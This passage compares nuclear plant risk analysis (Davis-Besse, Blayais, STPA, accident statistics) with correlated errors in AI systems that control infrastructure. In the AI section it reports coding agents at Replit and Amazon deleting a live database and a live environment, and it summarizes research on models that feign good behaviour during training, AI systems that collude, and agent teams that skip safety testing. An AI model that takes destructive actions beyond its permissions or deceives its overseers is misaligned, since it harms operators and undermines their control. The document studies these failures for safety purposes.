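| Leak | Chance in that year | What else would have had to fail | Chance of that | Chance of core damage |
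|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.026 | Debris blocks the sump, and the pumps cannot keep working | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0042 |
| Medium | 0.015 | Operators do not cool the reactor quickly, and debris destroys the high-pressure pumps | 0.06 × 1 | 0.0009 |
| Medium | 0.015 | Debris blocks the sump, and the pumps cannot keep working | 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small | 0.17 | Operators do not cool the reactor, and debris destroys the high-pressure pumps | 0.001 × 1 | 0.0002 |

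Other combinations bring the total to about 0.006, or one chance in 160. That is as much risk as nearly a century of operation at the plant would normally carry in the NRC's model. The figure is uncertain, especially because of the sump. When the analysts varied one main assumption at a time, most results fell between 0.002 and 0.03.

The faults were much more dangerous together than separately. By the same analysis, the corroded lid alone would have added about 0.0006 to the probability of core damage, the sump problem about 0.000001 and the pump problem about 0.000003. The combined figure is ten times their sum, because the lid made a leak likely and the other two faults weakened the response to it. The NRC's inspection system usually grades each fault separately to judge how serious each violation is, which is why those grades implied a much lower risk (NRC, 2004).

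The sump also shows that a fault tree can include a shared weakness but understate its importance. NRC traced the figure in its standard models, a one-in-20,000 chance of sump failure, to a risk study from 1989. The reactor safety study of 1975 had used one in a million, with little explanation. For a large leak at Davis-Besse, the 2005 estimate was one in five. The model had always included the sump as a single failure that could defeat both trains, but its probability was so small, and large leaks were so rare, that it hardly affected the result. Analysts therefore need to check where a shared component's failure probability came from, as well as whether the component appears in the tree.

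### What the precursor counts show

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts ten precursors in 2024 and 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began in 1979. Of the 74, two were classified as important and none as significant. For fiscal year 2025, the NRC reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which take significant precursors into account.

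The precursor count is a poor guide to total risk because the two important events account for about 65% of that risk. Both began with a loss of grid power, so one bad storm can add more risk than years of minor equipment faults. Diesel generator failures also produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the highest three-year total on record. Hunter found no statistically significant trend, but the increase deserves attention because the same generators would have to supply the plant in the next storm.

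### The flood at Blayais

The storm that struck the Blayais plant in south-western France on 27 December 1999 was a warning about flooding and shared power supplies, more than 11 years before Fukushima. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) describes the event in detail. The storm raised the water in the Gironde estuary, and waves of up to 2 metres washed over the plant's dyke. About 100,000 cubic metres of water flooded the area around Units 1 and 2.

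The water's route would have been hard to see on an ordinary system diagram. It ran into cable and steam trenches whose covers were not watertight, and from there into underground galleries. It burst open a fire door to Unit 1's electrical building, spread to the connected building at Unit 2, and reached the basements through gaps around pipes and cables. Unit 1 lost one of its two trains of essential cooling water. EDF, the owner, considered the low-pressure injection and containment spray pumps unavailable at both units.

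The storm also cut power lines and blocked the roads to the site for several hours. Diesel generators supplied Units 2 and 4, which had lost both their main and reserve grid connections. The reactors stayed cool, but the same storm that made the plant need its emergency equipment also damaged some of it and kept help away.

EDF had already worked out that the dyke was too low and planned to raise it in 2002. The original design had allowed for high tides and storm surges but not for large waves on top of them. After the flood, French engineers reviewed every nuclear site against 13 possible causes of flooding, including eight that the existing rule had left out, such as waves, heavy rain and rising groundwater. EDF also began planning for a three-day blackout instead of a one-day one. In a later inspection, however, ASN, the French nuclear regulator, found that two sites could not produce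 the completed checklist from their most recent flood alert.

Carnegie Endowment (2012) reports that other European countries also strengthened their plants and that Japanese operators knew about Blayais. Miyasaka, a former employee of Japan's atomic energy research institute, writes that Japanese nuclear journals and reports rarely mentioned such events. In 1993, a Japanese working group noted that France and the United States required protection against long blackouts. Japan's design guide still exempted companies from considering them, on the grounds that crews could restore the power lines or repair the generators.

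Tokai-2 provides better evidence than hindsight alone that Japan should have acted on the warning before Fukushima. The owner of this Japanese plant was partway through improving its flood protection when a smaller wave from the same tsunami arrived. Acton and Hibbs report that a new wall protected two pits containing seawater pumps, but workers had sealed the pipe openings in only one of them. Water entered the unsealed pit and disabled a pump that cooled one diesel generator. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the pumps for the other two generators.

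### The European stress tests

After Fukushima, European governments ordered a review of all their nuclear plants. These "stress tests" were paper studies with some site visits. Analysts assumed that an earthquake or flood exceeded the design level, or that the plant lost its power or cooling water, and worked out what would fail next and how long operators would have. They assumed that defences failed one after another, however unlikely that was. This is a good way to find cliff-edge effects, because nobody can dismiss a scenario as too unlikely.

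The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) describes the three stages of the stress tests. Owners assessed their own plants, national regulators reviewed the assessments, and more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries examined the national reports. The reviewers sent over 2,000 written questions to the regulators of the 17 participating countries.

National regulators concluded that no plant had to close, but nearly all needed improvements. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that at four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling water. Ten reactors had no earthquake instruments on site. Many plants had not finished improvements that countries had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so some of the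 weaknesses were already known. The Commission estimated that further work would cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

The reviewers compared countries that had worked largely separately, which exposed differences that a national regulator could easily have missed. But the process began with the owners' own assessments, and the reviewers visited only 23 of the 58 sites then operating in the European Union. They also found that countries had used inconsistent methods for natural hazards and had struggled to estimate how far plants could go beyond their design limits, which the tests were meant to determine.

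### Looking for unsafe control: STAMP and STPA

The methods described so far mostly look for equipment failures. At Three Mile Island, the injection pumps worked, but the operators turned them down because they misread the water level. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is designed for cases like this and treats safety as a control problem. Operators, computers, managers and regulators all act on a picture of the system's state, and an accident can happen when that picture is wrong, even if nothing has broken.

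STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same idea to a design before an accident. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst then asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon.

John Thomas, Leveson and a colleague tried STPA for the NRC on the main steam isolation valve of a pressurised-water reactor. This valve sits on the pipe that carries steam from a steam generator to the turbine. For the command "close the valve", the analysis runs roughly as follows:

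- **Not given:** if a tube in the steam generator has burst, radioactive water can escape through the steam pipe.
- **Given when it should not be:** if other cooling systems cannot take over, closing the valve removes the reactor's main route for getting rid of heat.
- **Given too late:** radioactive water escapes in the meantime, or a broken steam pipe cools the reactor too quickly.

If a tube bursts while the other cooling systems are down, closing the valve and leaving it open are both dangerous. A fault tree for "valve fails to close" would not reveal this conflict, because the valve may work perfectly. Designers have to decide which danger takes priority and make sure the software and the operators' procedures agree. The analyst then looks for reasons somebody might give the wrong command. For example, operators might wait because they expect the automatic system to close the valve,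 when that system has no sensor to detect the leak.

Leveson and Thomas write in their 2018 STPA handbook that in comparisons with fault trees and other traditional methods, STPA found all the same accident scenarios and many more, often involving software. They also report that in some trials on systems that had already had an accident, only STPA found the cause. These claims come from the method's developers, and a longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily more useful. Independent results are more mixed. In a 2019 comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, STPA and failure modes and effects analysis, an older method that examines components one by one, found almost all the same types of hazard in a car's collision-avoidance system.

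STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether a plant should first fix the valve logic or the flood doors. The Electric Power Research Institute has therefore combined STPA with fault trees for digital controls. STPA finds unsafe commands, and the fault trees show which matter most. This seems better than replacing risk assessment with STPA.

### Hindsight and the nearest cause

Investigators know which scenario happened, which gives them an advantage over designers but can also mislead them. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely beforehand. They were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them.

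NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* repeats the agency's view that the type of damage found at Davis-Besse was unforeseen. Before 2002, engineers had worried mainly that a cracked nozzle might break off, and had paid less attention to what the leaking water could do to the lid, which makes the mistake easier to understand. But a fair test of a missed warning is what people could have learned at the time with reasonable effort. The leak lasted six to eight years, which gave staff many chances to ask where the water was going, so the failure to foresee this exact damage does not excuse the failure to investigate.

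Investigations can also stop too early, as the first one at Salem did when it missed the stuck breakers. If an investigation of Davis-Besse had stopped at the cracked nozzle, it would have led to a new lid and little else. That would have left the sump problem, which was unrelated to the nozzle and had existed since the plant was built.

Investigators can always look for a further cause, and the causes they find depend partly on the method their organisation uses. In 2009, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight Swedish accident investigation manuals and concluded that investigators tend to find the kinds of cause their manual tells them to look for. A practical rule is to continue until the investigators find a change that would also prevent similar failures in other equipment. For the Salem breakers, that meant changing the maintenance and the tests as well as replacing the parts.

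### The 1975 study and its critics

The first full attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used fault trees and event trees to analyse two US plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. They estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. They found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, the main concern of earlier safety work.

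A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a small leak and a series of human errors destroyed the core at Three Mile Island, the kind of accident the study had correctly identified as a concern.

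The precursor programme was one result of Lewis's review. In 1982, the programme's researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe core damage would occur between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the 1975 estimate. The industry objected that this was far too high. Part of the gap arose because a few events, including Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire, dominated the result, and plants later corrected many of the weaknesses involved.

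### Predictions against the historical record

The world's nuclear power plants have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The accident frequency depends on what counts as an accident:

| What is counted | Number | Approximate frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Melted cores at large power reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 7,000 |
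| US power reactors only, in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The 1975 study's estimate | – | 1 in 20,000 |

If the 1975 figure applied everywhere, about one melted core would be expected in 20,000 reactor-years. If meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be 0.4%, but the three at Fukushima were not independent. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives a chance of about 8% for three or more accidents. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate was too low. Many later studies gave lower frequencies. At one in 200,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more separate accidents over the same 20,000 reactor-years would be about one in 6,500.

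Some critics would count more accidents. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, included early and experimental reactors and counted about a dozen with melted fuel. In 2016, the physicist Suvrat Raju compared the accident record with the industry's calculated frequencies and concluded that the record ruled out those frequencies with very high confidence, even allowing for differences between countries and periods. Vitázková and Cazzoli (2014), in *The Principle Of Defence-in-Depth In The Perspective Of Probabilistic Safety Analyses*, also compare real accidents with calculated results, and complain that defence in depth treats risk assessment as an afterthought.

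Defenders of the calculations reply that a worldwide average mixes very different reactors. The 1975 study did not cover reactors like Chernobyl's, and many plants have improved since their early years. Risk assessments also often covered only failures that begin inside the plant, so an accident caused by a tsunami does not show that their arithmetic was wrong. Estimates also depend on the statistical method. In 2014, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a model that gave recent experience more weight, and found that Fukushima alone raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year about tenfold.

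The objection about different machines is a good reason not to apply the figure of one in 4,000 to a modern reactor. The point about tsunamis is weaker. If a company presents a calculated frequency as the risk of its plant, leaving out floods makes the figure wrong for that purpose, however well the analysts modelled the pumps. The scope of risk assessments still varied greatly between European countries in 2012, according to the stress tests, so comparing two plants' figures could also be misleading.

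There is too little operating experience to establish the risk of the best modern plants. By the same rule that applies to software tests, showing with 95% confidence that core damage occurs less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take about 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world's reactors would need roughly 700 years to accumulate that, so the evidence for such a low rate has to come mainly from risk analysis and from how thoroughly people have searched for what the analysis omits.

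## AI-controlled infrastructure and correlated errors

Nuclear engineers have spent decades looking for dependencies that their analyses left out. Operators of AI systems have the same problem and much less experience with it. Their systems are also more alike than the equipment in nuclear plants, because a company can run exact copies of one model in thousands of places.

### Advice and direct control

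As of late 2026, AI drives cars without a human at the wheel, but in power grids and nuclear plants its documented role is mostly to advise people. Britain's grid operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of a tool that reads outage reports for its engineers. Direct control is more common in smaller systems around the grid. Software charges and discharges large batteries automatically, and since 2018 Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling of some data centres within limits its engineers set.

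Nuclear plants have been more cautious. The Diablo Canyon plant in California announced a generative AI system in 2024, but its purpose is to search the plant's documents.

Driverless cars are the clearest case of direct AI control. Waymo, the largest US operator, had about 3,000 cars in March 2026. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it requests advice from a remote operations team, which does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

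Regulators distinguish between advice and control in much the same way. The NRC's 2023 plan for AI sets out levels of autonomy, from a machine that assists human decisions to one that acts without human intervention. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which advises developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. In 2025, US, Australian and other government agencies published guidance on industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions, and that operators should keep oversight and fail-safe measures.

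Keeping AI in an advisory role does not by itself make the human an independent check. If operators read an AI recommendation before forming their own view, it can mislead a whole crew, as the pressuriser gauge did at Three Mile Island.

### What the copies share

Sites that run the same model share its mistakes, and they usually receive its updates at the same time. Shared updates have already caused widespread failures in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

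Different models may still rely on one cloud or communications provider. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and left a database service in Virginia without a working internet address. Other Amazon services that depended on the database then failed, as did many customers' websites and apps. Using two AI models from different companies would give an operator little protection from such an outage if both ran in the same region of the same cloud.

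Models can also share weaknesses through their origins. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines AI systems that write, defend and test software, and lists six things they may have in common:

- training data
- an earlier model from which both descend
- training methods and vendor
- the surrounding tools and instructions
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against

A second vendor's AI system is trained with different methods and perhaps built on a different underlying model, but both vendors may have trained on much the same public text. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs generated by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and that the models made broadly the same coding errors.

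Ghanem also proposes a way to measure this dependence. Engineers compare how often the checking model misses flaws they planted in programs with how often it misses flaws the writing model produced. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the writing model's, the writing model's flaws get through three times as often as they would if the two models failed independently. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this across writing, defending and testing together.

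An unusual event can expose a shared weakness in every copy of a model at once. A model that handles ordinary traffic well may have been trained on few examples of a city whose traffic lights are out, and a power cut puts all its copies in that situation at the same time.

### How often models make the same mistake

Several groups have measured shared errors by giving many language models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

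Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but unrelated models also shared many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested legal knowledge and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

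A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent voters. If k models have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, no number of extra models could raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

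Copies of one model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair looks independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none, with the same pairwise figures. For the same reason, there are separate alpha factors for the failure of two generators and the failure of three or four.

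*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The gap grew with the number of models. However, 17 is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would also look like a joint failure. On 79 science questions, the models never all failed when they could choose from a list, but they all failed on ten of the same questions when they had to write their own answers. Models controlling infrastructure would rarely have a list of answers to choose from, so multiple-choice tests may understate the risk that they all fail together.

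Choosing models from different families helps less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept a false claim. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. If both models have the same error rate p, the chance that both accept a false claim is

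p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this joint acceptance rate to 8.2%, while halving the error rate instead lowers it to 4.2%. In the experiment, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly. The more diverse pairs were not always as accurate, which offset part of the benefit.

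Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that does not require knowing the right answers. An operator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check misses the shared error, so passing it is weak evidence that the models are independent.

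### Hard questions or similar models

Models might fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed leaderboard data, allowing for each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This seriously challenges claims that models are unusually alike, but the adjustment has a weakness that Jo and colleagues demonstrate themselves. They estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard when every model makes the same mistake on it. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement nearly vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty from how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained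 only about 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions.

Two models that fail together are a poor check on each other whatever the cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If a situation is hard for every model, buying from another vendor won't help much, and the operator needs a different kind of protection, such as a physical limit or a simple program with fixed rules.

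More capable AI models seem to make more similar errors, although the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after allowing for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. But in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. All these studies used test questions rather than having models control equipment, and many of the models are now old.

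Two models can fail together less often even as their errors become more correlated. If each model's error rate falls from 20% to 5% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6, they fail together on about 3% of tasks instead of 9%, which makes the system safer. But when one model is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too rises from 44% to 62%, so the second model is a worse check on the first.

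### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But as the blackout continued, so many cars asked for confirmation that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over.

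More than 1,500 cars stalled, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a public hearing by the county transportation authority. City officials said stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the 1,500 figure covers stops of two minutes or more, and that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. At the time of the March hearing, Waymo had 70 remote operators for its national fleet.

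Such a system can quickly become overloaded when many cars need help at once, even if it has ample staff for normal demand. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and 70 operators can each handle two requests a minute. About eight requests arrive each minute, far below the capacity of 140. If a blackout makes every car request help once every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After half an hour, a new request has to wait about 13 minutes.

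The remote team was a shared support system, like cooling water that serves two emergency pumps. The event was also partly a cascade. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote operators handle each car separately.

In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, called the event an operational management failure rather than a failure of the cars' software. That description fits the staffing and communication problems, but the software's rules created the demand for help. Stopping to ask is a sensible precaution for one car but becomes a hazard when 1,500 cars do it. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale.

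Waymo has since updated the whole fleet. It can now notify the cars of a regional outage so that they don't have to request help at dark traffic signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the bottleneck, but also a human check, and it lets one mistaken instruction affect every car. The update may not help with other kinds of disruption. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area for a fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

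### Outages caused by AI agents

The cars in San Francisco were reacting to a power cut, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can start an outage itself. The best-documented cases come from computing rather than from grids or reactors. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, and Replit's chief executive apologised.

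The Financial Times reported a larger case in February 2026. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. The agent deleted the system's environment and rebuilt it, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's access permissions were broader than intended, and said the outage affected only a cost-tracking service in one part of China.

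Both explanations can be true. The agent chose a destructive action, and the permissions let it proceed without a second approval. As with the Browns Ferry lamp cables, the practical lesson is to check what a component can affect as well as what it is supposed to do.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers also use defence in depth, combining several alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as its developers intend) to keep models from causing harm. As with a nuclear plant's safety layers, this protects well only if the techniques fail under different conditions.

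Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

| Condition | Techniques vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the technique's cost | 2 | 1 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
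| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training causes wider misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another on ratings by an AI, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, so combining them may add much less protection than three independent techniques would.

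Dung and Mai found more promise in pairing debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, with representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. In their table, the two methods share only one definite weakness, the dangerous carry-over from training. It is still unclear whether developers can combine them in practice.

Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical. They ran no experiments, and the marks in their table are not probabilities of failure. Some marks also conflict with their explanation. In the table, they mark iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Their work is a useful list of dependencies to test, like an early fault tree without numbers.

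### Teams of agents check less

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, each running in its own conversation. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent using the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The program could not do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance safety against cost.

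The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models to compare a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about five for the remaining two.

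Capability did not consistently predict the gap. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore cannot judge a team from tests of one agent, or from the team's results on a different task.

In the sepsis task, the teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, found fewer dangerous results, and were less likely to fix those they found. Agents tended to stay within their assigned part of the work. When the researchers adjusted statistically for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 points to about four. This supports diffuse responsibility as the explanation but does not prove it. Another AI model labelled the behaviour from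 the agents' records, and the same analysis explained the recommender results much less well.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable:

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work | Unreliable, even when reviewers looked for safety problems |
| A group chat | Some improvement with two models on the sepsis task |
| A written safety specification | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
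| One agent with responsibility for the safety of the whole program | Often effective |
| A safety lead and a written specification | The most reliable |

The safety lead could change any part of the program and had to make sure it all worked safely. The written specification seems to have helped in a different way, by making the agents more cautious without making them test more.

These results resemble the shirking that Sagan warned about, and the warning about Davis-Besse that several groups could have sent. But all the agents in a team, including the safety lead, ran on the same model, so although a named lead can make sure that somebody tests the whole system, it cannot be relied on to notice a mistake that the model tends to make.

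### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Software does not wear out, and every copy has the same errors, so testing each copy in turn reveals much less than testing each of a plant's diesel generators. The value of software tests depends on the variety of situations they cover.

Failure data are scarce for both reactors and AI systems. Well-run reactors have few failures. AI systems can produce a lot of operating experience, but frequent changes make the older records less relevant. Under the testing rule for software, about 300,000 crossings without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that a car fails at no more than one dark signal in 100,000. At 7,000 crossings a day, Waymo's cars would need about six weeks of continuous blackout to reach that number. Crossings in one city on one night are also too similar to count as independent tests, and a major update could restart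 the count.

Software has the advantage that an operator can repair every copy at once, whereas EDF had to inspect and replace its cracked pipes reactor by reactor. But a bad update can reach every copy the same way. Operators can limit the damage by sending each update to a few sites first, but a small trial can miss a rare flaw. If a flaw stops a car once in every 1,000 days of driving, a week's trial on 30 cars has only about a 19% chance of revealing it, while a fleet of 3,000 would have about three stoppages a day. A flaw that appears only in a blackout would probably go undetected in the trial and then affect many cars at once.

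AI may also find faults that people miss. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 US government competition, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real programs. An AI monitor can also watch far more equipment than a human operator. The monitor is most useful as a separate layer if it differs from the system it monitors in more than name or vendor. Ghanem recommends adding mathematical proofs and fixed-rule tools, which do not share a learned model's blind spots for the faults they cover. People would still decide what the system should do, take responsibility for it and be able to stop it.

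Stopping does not always make a system safe, however. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, a stopped car may block an ambulance, and a power grid cannot be shut off without harm. An operator therefore has to plan for every copy of the AI stopping at once, including how people will keep essential services running without it.
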